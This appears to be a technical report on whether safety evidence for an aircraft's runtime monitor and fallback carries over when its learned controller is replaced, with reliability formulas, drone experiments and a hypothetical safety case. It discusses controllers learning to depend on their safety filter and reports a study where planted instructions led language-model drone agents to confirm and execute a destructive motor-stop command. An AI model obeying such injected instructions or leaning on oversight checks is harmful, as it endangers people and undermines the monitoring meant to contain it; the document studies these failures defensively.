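Developers will probably replace an aircraft's learned controller many times while keeping the same monitor and fallback, and they would like to reuse the safety evidence. Reusing it is harder with a more capable controller than with the small revisions programmes make between flights, because the new controller may fly manoeuvres the old one never attempted.

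### The black-box argument

The case for keeping the evidence rests on a short proof about a switching filter of the kind defined in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022). The filter passes on a command only if the aircraft would still be in the safe set, from which the fallback can always recover it. Otherwise the fallback takes over and keeps the aircraft in that set. An aircraft that starts in the safe set is therefore still there after any number of cycles.

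This proof assumes only that the controller issues commands, so the result is the same for a neural network, a human pilot or a random-number generator. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applies the same reasoning to training, where the system meets its specification no matter how slowly the controller learns.

To apply the proof to an aircraft, an engineer needs three premises:

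1. The monitor treats the controller as a black box, so it works equally well whatever produces the commands.
2. The fallback can recover from every state the monitor permits.
3. The monitored limits cover every relevant hazard.

If all three premises are true, replacing the controller can't make the aircraft unsafe. The reasoning is valid, but the proof concerns a mathematical model, and the premises may not hold for a real aircraft.

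### Where the proof depends on the model

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter whose guarantee doesn't depend on the choice of flight controller. The filter was tested only in simulation. The model assumes negligible angle of attack and sideslip, and the guarantee sets no limit on how hard the filter can make the aircraft accelerate or rotate. An early version could change the aircraft's speed and pitch but could not make it bank. When the aircraft flew towards a geofence, this version slowed it to a stop in front of the boundary, which is safe in the model but would make a real aeroplane fall. The team then designed a version that could also bank and turn.

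Sensing can also break the guarantee. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues flew real quadrotors indoors to imitate one spacecraft inspecting another. In one test, they paired the filter with a conventional controller designed to cause a collision. Using simulated positions, the filter held the simulated spacecraft at the required 10 metres. When they used measured positions instead, the craft crossed the boundary, although it stayed close to 10 metres and didn't collide.

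Timing is the third weak point. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) proves that a simulated drone that follows its commands exactly will never come too close to an obstacle it remembers. The drone in the experiments took 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a command and then lagged behind it. The filter also ignored obstacles the camera had not seen in the past 15 seconds and assumed obstacles never move. Lee therefore claims no safety guarantee for the system as tested.

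How much such errors matter depends on the controller. Suppose a monitor's model omits a 0.3-second delay, and its safety margin is 30 metres. A controller that approaches the boundary at 50 metres per second uses up 15 metres of the margin during the delay, so the flight record shows no violation. With the same monitor, a controller that approaches at 200 metres per second uses up 60 metres and breaks the limit the first time, exposing the error. The Guardrails theorem has a similar weakness because it also rests on a simplified model.

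The black-box premise can also fail because of timing. In Lee's system, the network's decisions and the filtered commands ran in the same single-threaded program, so a slow decision delayed the commands. A larger network on the same computer could therefore delay the filtered commands. If a monitor was calibrated on examples of dangerous flying from an earlier controller, the new controller may get into danger in ways those examples don't cover.

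### Demands, failures and unmonitored hazards

A simple formula shows how a change of controller affects safety:

accident rate = d × p + u

Here d is the number of demands per hour, p is the probability of failure on demand, and u is the hourly rate of accidents from hazards that no limit covers. The following figures are invented, and u is zero at first.

If a controller causes 0.01 demands per hour and the protection fails on 1% of them, the accident rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one accident in 10,000 hours. If a more aggressive controller causes 0.5 demands per hour, in states where the protection fails 5% of the time, the rate is 2.5 × 10⁻² per hour, or one in 40 hours. The accident rate is 250 times as high with the same monitor and fallback.

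Most of the increase comes from the demand rate, which rose fiftyfold. Even if the protection had still failed on only 1% of demands, there would have been an accident every 200 hours. The demand rate affects the accident rate unless p is exactly zero. The proof is meant to guarantee that p is zero, but no flight programme can show this by testing.

A new controller can also make the accident rate fall:

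| Hypothetical controller | Demands per hour (d) | Failure on demand (p) | Unmonitored accidents per hour (u) | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 1% | 0 | 10⁻⁴ |
| More aggressive | 0.5 | 5% | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻² |
| Better at staying within limits | 0.001 | 1% | 0 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Fewer demands, but harder ones | 0.001 | 20% | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fewer demands, but a new unmonitored hazard | 0.001 | 1% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

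Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed something like the fourth row when they simulated a self-driving car with a separate safety monitor. Improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. Extra training could even make the car as a whole less safe while making the controller's own behaviour safer.

A hypothetical calculation shows how accidents could increase even as demands on the protection fall. In 100,000 hours, an old controller causes 990 easy demands, on which the protection fails 0.5% of the time, and 10 hard ones, on which it fails half the time. That gives about 10 accidents. Further training halves the total number of demands, but the new controller flies more ambitiously and causes 450 easy demands and 50 hard ones. At the same failure rates, the number of accidents rises to about 27, although someone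 looking only at the demand rate would think the aircraft had become twice as safe.

### Six controllers under one shield

Lee's simulations show what can happen when the controller changes but the protection stays the same. A small camera-guided drone had to fly between waypoints in computer-generated forests. The network controlling it first learned by imitating a planner that had a full map of the trees. The network then flew practice missions while the planner supplied the correct command for each situation it encountered, and Lee retrained it on those corrections.

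Three rounds of this produced six versions of the network. Lee flew each version on the same 180 test missions, with and without a "shield". The shield kept a record of nearby obstacles, removed the part of a command that would bring the drone too close to them, and backed the drone away if it got too close anyway. A mission that reached its time limit counted as a time-out.

| Version of the network | Crashes without the shield | Crashes with it | Time-outs with it | Seconds per mission of obstacle corrections |
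|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 72.2% | 22.2% | 23.3% | 12.9 |
| Round 2 | 80.0% | 38.3% | 16.7% | 11.8 |
| Round 3, last command hidden from the network | 82.2% | 36.1% | 14.4% | 12.6 |
| Round 3, last command and speed hidden | 77.2% | 42.8% | 10.0% | 11.1 |
| Round 3, both hidden in half the training data | 76.1% | 35.0% | 16.1% | 11.9 |
| Round 3, extra weight on changes of command | 80.6% | 26.1% | 21.7% | 13.5 |

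The shield greatly reduced crashes for every version, which supports the black-box argument. But the remaining crash rate depended strongly on the controller. The versions in the fourth and sixth rows crashed about equally often without the shield, yet with the same shield one crashed on 77 missions and the other on 47. Their crash rates without it would not have predicted that difference.

The amount of intervention was also a poor guide. The version that needed the least obstacle correction crashed most often, and the two that needed the most crashed least. This is probably because a crash ends the mission, leaving the shield less time to act. A reviewer who compared seconds of intervention per mission might have chosen the worst controller, so reports should give flying time and outcome alongside intervention counts.

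In a trial of 36 missions with the final design, the shield had taken over and was flying the drone in seven of the nine crashes. In the same trial, two drones hit the ground while descending at about 3 metres per second, although the network's commands were limited to 2 metres per second. The shield's altitude floor was 0.8 metres, and Lee counted anything below 0.3 metres as ground contact. At 3 metres per second, a drone covers that half-metre in 0.17 seconds, which leaves almost no time to respond. The floor might have been adequate for slower descents.

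Training results under supervision were misleading too. During practice missions, the planner took over whenever the drone got into trouble. With this help, the round 1 network completed 82.6% of missions and the round 2 network 94.0%. Alone on the test missions, round 1 succeeded 21.1% of the time and round 2 only 12.8%. An aircraft programme that ranks its agents by the results of protected flights could also misjudge which agent performs better unaided.

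The drones flew slowly, at just over one metre per second, among stationary trees, and Lee trained each version only once. The later versions were no more capable than the first, so the experiment tested the effect of changing a controller, not of improving one. It still shows that a shield's performance with one network cannot be assumed for the next, at least when the shield has no working guarantee.

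### Commands that are safe but wrong

A monitor can work correctly and still miss a hazard it has no limit for. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied this in a road-driving simulator by injecting faulty commands that were safe for the car at that moment but would make it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or exceed its fuel budget.

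Without any protection, the car completed 44% of 108 missions. With a conventional monitor and fallback, it also completed 44%. The monitor checked for collisions and the edge of the road, and detected none of the faulty missions. This result is partly due to the experiment's design, which gave the monitor no information about checkpoints or fuel. But any aircraft has the same limitation if its monitor covers g, speed and altitude but not the purpose of the flight.

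Tsai and Hariri's own mission-level monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected commands that would make the mission impossible, which raised the success rate to 73%. In a smaller test, with 36 missions per arrangement, they replaced the rule-based source of commands with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network succeeded in 28% of missions on its own, 25% with conventional protection and 75% with the mission-level monitor.

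Adding limits therefore works only for hazards that someone has anticipated, and only if the fallback can handle them. In all 30 missions that failed despite the wider monitor, the fallback activated but did not prevent the failure. The wider monitor also activated the fallback more often, about five times per mission compared with 1.4 for the conventional monitor.

A more capable controller makes this problem harder because operators will give it more to do. An agent that only turns and climbs can cause harm mainly by hitting something or overstressing the aircraft. If a later agent also chooses targets, it could pursue a friendly aircraft at a safe speed and distance, or follow a decoy until it had too little fuel to return. Neither mistake would trip a safety system that monitors only the aircraft's own motion, so a low trip count would not show that the agent avoids such mistakes.

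### Controllers that rely on the protection

A controller trained with the filter switched on may learn to rely on it, whereas the black-box argument assumes that the controller's behavior does not depend on the filter. If the filter silently corrects a dangerous command, the aircraft stays safe and the network still receives its reward, so training does little to discourage such commands.

Hamilton and colleagues tested for this by training 880 agents in simulation, either with one of four kinds of runtime assurance or with none. They varied whether the agent was penalised for interventions and whether it learned from the corrected command, and they repeated each arrangement with ten random starting points. They then flew each trained agent 100 times and compared its performance with runtime assurance on and off. They concluded that training with runtime assurance "always runs the risk of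 forming dependence". Developers therefore have to check for dependence, although the conclusion does not mean that every agent developed it.

The team ran such a large study because it had tried to reproduce earlier comparisons of safe and ordinary reinforcement learning and found that some had given the safe agents easier starting conditions or better-tuned settings. Once it corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

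A learned controller can benefit from relying on its runtime protection. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that also choose how long to wait before issuing the next command. The test problems include a pendulum and a quadrotor and appear to be simulated. With a protective fallback in place, a controller needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps, because it could wait longer and rely on the fallback. In a variant with a fixed waiting time, the fallback acted on 80.6% of the pendulum's steps.

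Relying on the protection is dangerous when it is unavailable. Suppose an electrical fault disables it for one minute. A controller that needs it once in 100 hours has about one chance in 6,000 of needing it during that minute, compared with a 39% chance for a controller that has learned to rely on it every two minutes. The dependent controller's flight record could be spotless until then. Dependence also makes the monitor harder to adjust later, because moving a limit changes the behaviour the controller learned to rely on.

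Training without the filter doesn't solve the problem by itself. Dunlap and colleagues' quadrotor flights used networks trained to inspect a spacecraft, with no safety limits during training. When the team switched the filter on for one of these networks, the filter enforced the speed limits but intervened much more often than a backup should. The quadrotor stayed on task but no longer inspected every point.

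### Why a better controller may need less protection

There are equally good reasons to expect a better controller to reduce demands. A controller that predicts the aircraft's motion more accurately should reach limits by accident less often. It may also approach them more slowly, which makes the fallback's job easier, and avoid some of the mission errors that no monitor covers. The terms d, p and u in the formula could therefore all fall.

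*Failing with Grace* (2021) gives some evidence that training can achieve this. It describes a method for retraining a robot's neural-network controllers to stay inside a safe set. Retraining reduced the calculated bound on the volume of starting states from which the robot might leave that set. The reductions were 85%, 54% and 31% for three controllers. Away from the edge of the safe set, the example controller behaved much as before. The bound doesn't measure how often the robot would need protection, and the controllers became somewhat worse at their original objective. Even so, the same protection would probably have needed to intervene less.

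Whether a more capable aircraft controller moves in this direction depends largely on what its developers reward. In air combat, capability means winning, and the tightest turn is often right at the g limit. In an invented example, a win earns 100 points, and flying closer to the limit raises the chance of winning by five percentage points and the chance of a safety trip by 20. With a 10-point penalty per trip, flying closer gains the agent 5 points on average and loses it 2, so better training will teach it to fly closer. With a 50-point penalty, the average loss is 10 points, so better training will teach it to stay farther from the limit.

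Published flights don't show which effect is stronger. The agents in Have Remy reportedly pulled just under their 6 g limit, which could mean they had learned to stay within the limit or were always close to exceeding it. Data on how often each of the X-62A's agents tripped the protection would show whether the better agents needed it more or less.

### What to measure again

A change of controller affects some kinds of evidence much more than others.

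| Evidence | After a change of controller |
|---|---|
| Ground tests of sensors, wiring and thresholds | Carry over if that equipment is unchanged |
| Proof that the monitor and fallback work | Keep the logic, but check its assumptions at the new controller's speeds and attitudes |
| Fallback's record of successful recoveries | Carry over for similar takeover states only |
| Reaction time of the monitor and fallback | Measure again if they share a computer or data link with the controller |
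| Rates of demands and false trips | Measure again |
| Aircraft's state at each takeover | Measure again |
| Controller's behaviour without protection | Measure again, in simulation |
| List of hazards without a limit | Analyse again, especially if the controller has new tasks |

The demand rate is the easiest measure to check for signs of a problem. If a new controller caused 0.5 demands per hour, the chance of seeing none in ten hours would be less than 1%. Confirming that the rate is low takes longer. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.01 per hour requires about 300 hours without a demand. Simulation can give an early estimate, and a large difference between the simulated and flown rates is a warning sign.

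Part of the fallback's record can often carry over. Suppose a team has 299 successful recoveries with the old controller, which put the failure probability below 1%. Simulations of the new controller suggest that 90% of its takeovers will start from similar states and 10% from steeper, faster ones. If nothing is known about recoveries from the steeper states, the worst-case failure probability is about 11%. Twenty-nine successful provoked recoveries from those states would reduce it to roughly 2%. The team would still need new tests, but far fewer than if it started again.

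*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) proposes three measures that suit this comparison: how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much the monitor reduces performance. Lee's crash and time-out rates correspond roughly to these measures and show why all three are necessary. For the round 1 network, the shield cut the crash rate by 50 percentage points, to 22%, and raised the time-out rate by about 20 points. For the round 3 network with its last command and speed hidden, it cut the crash rate by 34 points, to 43%, and raised the time-out rate by only 7 points. The shield therefore protected the second network less, although it also interfered less with its performance.

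Engineers can also check the proof's assumptions during flight. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier method by Fulton and Platzer that uses two monitors. One checks whether the controller's command is safe according to the model, and the other checks whether the real system still behaves as the model predicts. On an aircraft, the second monitor might compare the predicted and measured turn rate after each command. If a new controller triggers this monitor more often than the old one did, the aircraft is flying where the proof is unreliable, and the team would know this before a recovery failed.

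## Combining flight records with other evidence

Fourteen clean takeovers or 21 clean flights establish little by themselves, but engineers can combine them with evidence from proofs, simulations and fault injection, which means introducing faults on purpose. Combining the results is difficult because several pieces of evidence may depend on the same mistaken assumption.

### What each kind of evidence contributes

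A proof can cover every case in its model, which no number of tests can do. For a drone that follows another, Slagel and colleagues reduce safety to three claims. First, the follower starts in a safe state. Second, it stays safe while the untrusted controller flies it, and whenever the monitor calls for a switch, it is in a state that the fallback can handle. Third, from any such state, the fallback keeps the follower safe for as long as the fallback is flying it. The proof also requires both drones to stay between a minimum and a maximum speed, and the follower to brake at a fixed rate. Engineers have to measure these properties of the aircraft in flight.

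Simulation allows many trials, including ones too dangerous to fly. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, connected large language models to small drones through a server that checks every command against limits such as a geofence. In simulation, they ordered the models 110 times to fly far outside the permitted area, and no drone left it. But the models often refused the order and issued only 62 out-of-bounds commands, all of which the server blocked. If each of those commands tested the geofence independently, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability is 4.7%, compared with 2.7% if it had been tested 110 times.

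Fault injection produces failures that might not happen by chance for years. In the same study, the researchers planted false instructions telling a model to carry out a destructive command. To confirm such a command, the server sends a code that the model must return. Under persistent injection, models returned the code and stopped the motors, a weakness that ordinary missions would probably never have exposed. The researchers propose confirming such commands over a channel that the model can't write to, but they have not built this.

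Only real flights include the effects that engineers left out of their models. Two of the real drones had altitude faults that their autopilots, the safety layer and the language model all failed to detect. On one, nearby electronics had warmed the barometer by about 10 °C. Air from the propellers cooled it at take-off, which made the drone appear to climb. The autopilot descended to compensate, so the displayed altitude stayed steady. The error was 0.5 to 0.9 metres per degree. Three degrees of cooling, for example, could produce an error of 2.7 metres, on flights with a 3-metre ceiling. The other drone's altitude estimate drifted while it waited on the ground.

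### Errors that the evidence shares

The barometer fault also shows how separate checks can fail together. The autopilot, the safety layer and the language model all relied on the same altitude data, and the researchers used the drone's telemetry to score the trials. A flight could have looked correct in every record even if the drone was at the wrong height.

In a jet programme, the aerodynamic model is a likely source of shared error because engineers may use the same one to train the controller, run the simulator and prove the fallback safe. Suppose a proof, a simulation campaign and a set of fault tests each have a 10% chance of missing a certain flaw. If they miss it independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If there is also a 5% chance that an error in the shared model hides the flaw from all three, that figure rises to about 5.1%. More work with the same model would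 hardly reduce it.

Reviewers can look for shared errors by tracing each important number, such as turn rate or control delay, to its source. If the proof and the simulator take the turn rate from the same file, their agreement doesn't show that the turn rate is correct. A few flights that measure it could be more useful than many uneventful flight hours. The Guardrails flights provided this kind of check by revealing the g overshoot that the team's model had left out.

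### Keeping real and simulated trials apart

Ramos Silva and Burke report that 25 of 27 scored trials with real drones succeeded. They treat these trials as demonstrations and calculate no confidence interval for them. They write that they never pool them with simulated trials, but they include the 27 in a total of 1,037 trials with a failure rate of 11.9%. Leaving them out would change that rate only to 12.0%.

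That change is small, which is a good argument for the rule. Even if the system had failed all 27 trials on a real drone, the overall failure rate would have been 14.3%, and a reader who saw only that figure would not have suspected that every real trial had failed.

The real trials also differed from one another. Models from five providers each completed a new mission on two drones, succeeding in all ten combinations. This took 20 attempts, so any success rate would depend on whether it counted combinations or attempts. The operator also adjusted the instructions during the day. When the researchers told one model that the drone was real, it added a health check before take-off that it had left out in simulation.

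Leaving out the interval could mislead readers, though. If the 27 trials were independent repeats, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 2% to 23%. That range is too wide to rely on the flights for a rate, but readers who see only "25 out of 27" may find it reassuring.

Keeping simulated and flight evidence strictly separate can also waste information, since a fallback that has worked 3,000 times in a good simulator is more likely to work in the air. A reviewer could count each simulated demand as a fraction of a real one. In an invented example, 14 real demands without a failure give an upper limit of 19% on the fallback's failure rate. Adding 3,000 simulated demands without a failure lowers the limit to 6.6% if each counts as a hundredth of a real one, and to about 1% if each counts as a tenth. The limit therefore depends mostly on the chosen fraction, which can't be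 determined from the simulations.

The rule against pooling is sound, but reviewers should still calculate an interval when the real trials are similar enough, such as 14 comparable demands on one fallback. They can then treat simulation results as a reason for prior confidence in the fallback, which keeps the influence of those results visible.

### Two channels, one of which may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to combine test results with confidence in a design. It considers a system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is complicated and will sometimes fail, while channel B is so simple that it may be "perfect", meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a protection system with about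 100,000 lines of code has a much simpler hard-wired system beside it.

The result is

P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

where p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand, and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect.

The two channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about its design, so A's failure on one demand does not make a fault in B any more likely. The probability that A fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels would be wrong, because a demand that causes one to fail is often hard enough to cause the other to fail too.

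The multiplication assumes that the reviewer knows both probabilities. In practice, a doubt about one channel can spread to the other. If A fails in testing because engineers misunderstood a requirement, B may contain the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add C, the probability of a fault common to both channels:

P(both channels fail on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A and P_B are the reviewer's estimates, leaving common faults aside. In the paper's example, C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻², which gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing both P_A and P_B to 10⁻⁴ would cut their product to 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the bound at about 10⁻⁵.

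### How far a monitor and fallback meet the conditions

For aircraft, Littlewood and Rushby give a version in which a simple monitor watches a working system:

failure rate ≤ M + F × P

The bound on the failure rate is M + F × P, where F is the hourly rate at which the working system would break a safety limit, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the hourly rate of failures caused by parts the system and monitor share. Suppose a learned controller would break a limit once in ten hours, the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and shared parts cause one failure in 10,000 hours. The bound is then 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0011 per hour, or about one failure in 900 hours.

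The 1% is the chance that the monitor's design contains a dangerous fault, not the share of violations that the monitor misses. The bound assumes that a faulty monitor misses every violation.

Runtime assurance only partly meets the conditions. The formula covers detection, while some larger system, such as a second computer that takes over, handles the response. On an aircraft with a learned controller, the fallback has to fly the recovery, so the claim of perfection must cover the monitor, the switch and the fallback together. That claim might be credible for a simple cap on g, but it is much harder to defend for a recovery turn that depends on wind and airspeed. On the X-62A, a human pilot completes the recovery.

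Shared parts are another weak point. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel pumping could not send its commands. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning system did not use its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. A similar dependence arises if a learned controller and its monitor share an altitude source.

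A monitor can also work as designed and still do harm. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, the aircraft stalled and rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated roll rates that high as faulty data and triggered a reset that blanked the main displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitored limit matches the real danger better on some demands than on others, so engineers should measure the reliability of that match and not claim that it is perfect.

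Finally, F is the learned controller's failure rate, which no programme has published and which engineers have to measure again after changing the controller. They can still use the bound to see which numbers are missing. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the two-channel result to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is very close to zero. This more realistically describes a fallback operating in real flight conditions.

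### Fourteen clean demands and 90% prior confidence

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combine confidence in a design with a clean test record. In the illustration here, a reviewer is 90% confident that a fallback is perfect before seeing it handle 14 independent demands without a failure. If it is imperfect, it fails on each demand with an unknown probability q. By Bayes' rule, the expected probability of failure on the next demand is

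0.1 × q × (1 − q)¹⁴ ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)¹⁴)

Since q is unknown, the reviewer uses the value that gives the highest expected failure probability. That value is about 6.9%, which gives an expected failure probability of 0.27%. A much larger q would be very unlikely after 14 demands without a failure, and a much smaller one would add little to the expected failure probability. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading the remaining 10% of belief over many values of q cannot give a worse result.

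The 14 demands alone give an upper confidence limit of 19% on the failure rate, because a fallback that failed on 19% of demands would have only a 5% chance of working on all 14. This limit is not directly comparable with the 0.27%, which is the chance of failure on the next demand, averaged over all the failure rates the reviewer considers possible.

Most of the difference comes from the prior. After the same 14 demands, a reviewer who initially thought every failure probability from 0 to 100% equally likely would put the chance of failure on the next demand at 1/16, or 6.3%. Using an expectation instead of a confidence limit therefore divides the figure by three, and the 90% confidence in perfection divides it by a further 23.

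| Prior confidence that the fallback is perfect | Worst-case expected failure probability after 14 clean demands | After 299 clean demands |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3% | 0.37% |
| 50% | 1.9% | 0.09% |
| 90% | 0.27% | 0.013% |
| 99% | 0.026% | 0.001% |

Raising the prior from 90% to 99% has the same effect as about 140 more clean demands, so a reviewer should examine the prior at least as closely as the flight records.

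Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support a prior. One uses evidence that similar products built by the same team have proved free of faults. The other uses the share of faults that engineers' checks usually catch. For example, suppose similar designs contain an average of two dangerous faults before checking, and the checks catch 95% of them. That leaves an average of 0.1 faults and, if faults occur at random, a 90% chance of none. Both methods rely on past products, and nobody can be certain those were free of faults. For a first fallback on a new aircraft, there may be no comparable products.

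The worst-case calculation is also easy to misuse. At the worst value of q, the chance that the fallback is imperfect falls from 10% to 3.9%, but this is not a cautious estimate, because the chance would still be 9.9% if q were 0.1%. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against taking any other measure, including this one, from a calculation designed to give the worst prediction of future reliability. They also warn that an "ignorance" prior is not necessarily cautious. If the reviewer spread the remaining 10% evenly over all values of q, the predicted chance of failure would be 0.05%, about a sixth of the worst case.

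The small figure applies to one demand. Over a long service life, the worst-case chance of at least one failure rises towards 10%, the original chance that the fallback is imperfect. The calculation also requires the demands to be independent. Muhammad (2025) derives worst-case predictions for future failure-free operation and also models failures as independent events with a constant probability.

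A single failure invalidates the argument, because a perfect fallback cannot fail. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, since engineers normally withdraw a supposedly fault-free product after a failure and look for the cause. For example, if the small g overshoots in the Guardrails flights count as failures, a reviewer can't claim that Guardrails is perfect.

### What airworthiness guidance asks for

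MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's handbook of airworthiness criteria, assumes that engineers can verify a controller directly. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) examined how a neural network with a filter that corrects its commands could comply. In the two handbook sections they studied, they found two criteria that are impractical to meet by testing the network itself. Criterion 14.3.3 calls for evaluating whether the software contributes to hazards, and 15.2.3 calls for a plan to verify every function.

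They propose to meet both with a structured version of the black-box argument, in which the filter keeps the aircraft within its limits whatever the network commands. To support the filter's limits, engineers would supply reviewed constraints signed off by the authority, models of the aircraft and its disturbances, known delays, a mathematical derivation, and tests of normal and extreme cases. They would also have to show that the aircraft follows its commands closely enough, and the g overshoots in the Guardrails flights would be evidence against this. For 14.3.3, the argument covers only the hazards that the filter's limits prevent.

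The industry standard for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269-21, allows untrusted functions that have not gone through the usual development checks. According to Brat and Pai, designers following the standard should not use runtime assurance to make up for a poor design. The fallback's output must be available when the switch selects it, exactly one source may command the aircraft at a time, and designers must handle delays and jolts during the changeover. Brat and Pai's NASA recommendations are stricter about the untrusted function, which keeps its own assurance obligations. Brat and Pai also recommend that engineers check that the conditions assumed for the monitor and fallback match those in actual use, analyse hazards the monitor introduces, and record its data for later study. Their recommendations set no minimum number of flights or demands.

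Civil regulators have not settled on a method. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its first roadmap for AI safety in August 2024, and slides from the FAA (2024) list runtime assurance under supporting research. The agency wants to proceed in small steps, use existing regulation where it can, and distinguish AI that has finished learning from AI that still learns in service. Weitering (2024) notes in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that the roadmap gives no dates for milestones. Before the roadmap, the FAA and NASA had sought research on runtime assurance. The resulting paper, *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), compares runtime assurance with ordinary software assurance on a hypothetical electric aircraft.

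The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply the framework to each area of aviation. EASA took comments on a new issue of its AI concept paper until August 2026. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described that issue as proposed. Developers therefore cannot yet treat these documents as finished requirements.

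Safety arguments made of explicit claims will probably be useful whatever the final rules are. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) uses premise-based arguments for software that lines an aircraft up with a runway, at DAL A, the most demanding design assurance level.

### A safety argument for a hypothetical aircraft

In this invented example, an uncrewed jet with a learned controller will fly training missions over a closed range in fair weather. The claim is that the controller will cause a crash or boundary breach less than once per 10,000 flight hours on average. The argument has seven steps. If any result in the last column occurs, the programme stops flying the learned controller until engineers change the design and rebuild the affected steps.

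| Step | Evidence that supports it | Result that stops the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The monitored limits cover every way in which the controller could cause a crash or breach. | Hazard analysis, checked against flight incidents | A dangerous event that no limit covers |
| 2. In the model, the fallback can recover from every state the monitor permits. | Computer-checked proof | A permitted state with no safe recovery |
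| 3. The real jet behaves as the proof assumes. | Flight measurements of turn rate, delay and speed loss, compared with simulation | A measurement outside the assumed range |
| 4. The monitor and fallback have a 90% chance of containing no dangerous design fault. | The proof, independent code review and the developer's record with similar systems | A serious fault found after the checks that should have caught it |
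| 5. The protection works in the air. | 299 clean provoked demands, spread over many flights and covering the takeover states expected in service | Any failure on demand |
| 6. Faults that both endanger the jet and disable its protection occur no more than twice in 100,000 hours. | Component failure data, and fault injection on the ground and at a safe height | A single fault that does both and is likelier than this |
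| 7. The controller needs the protection no more than 0.02 times per hour. | 400 hours with the controller in command, in the conditions planned for service | 14 or more demands in those 400 hours |

Simulation supports several steps but cannot prove any of them on its own. Engineers can use it to search for bad states in step 2, choose the provoked demands in step 5 and estimate the demand rate before flight in step 7. All of this work may rely on the same aerodynamic model, so step 3 comes before the provoked demands.

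Suppose every step succeeds. With 90% prior confidence and 299 clean demands, the worst-case expected failure probability is 0.013% per demand. At 0.02 demands per hour, this adds 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. Shared faults add another 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the list of limits in step 1 is complete, the total is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or one failure in 44,000 hours, which meets the claim.

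Almost 90% of that total comes from the shared faults in step 6, where the flight record provides the least evidence. Another 299 clean demands would reduce the total by only about 6%. Giving the monitor its own altitude sensor and power supply would reduce it much more.
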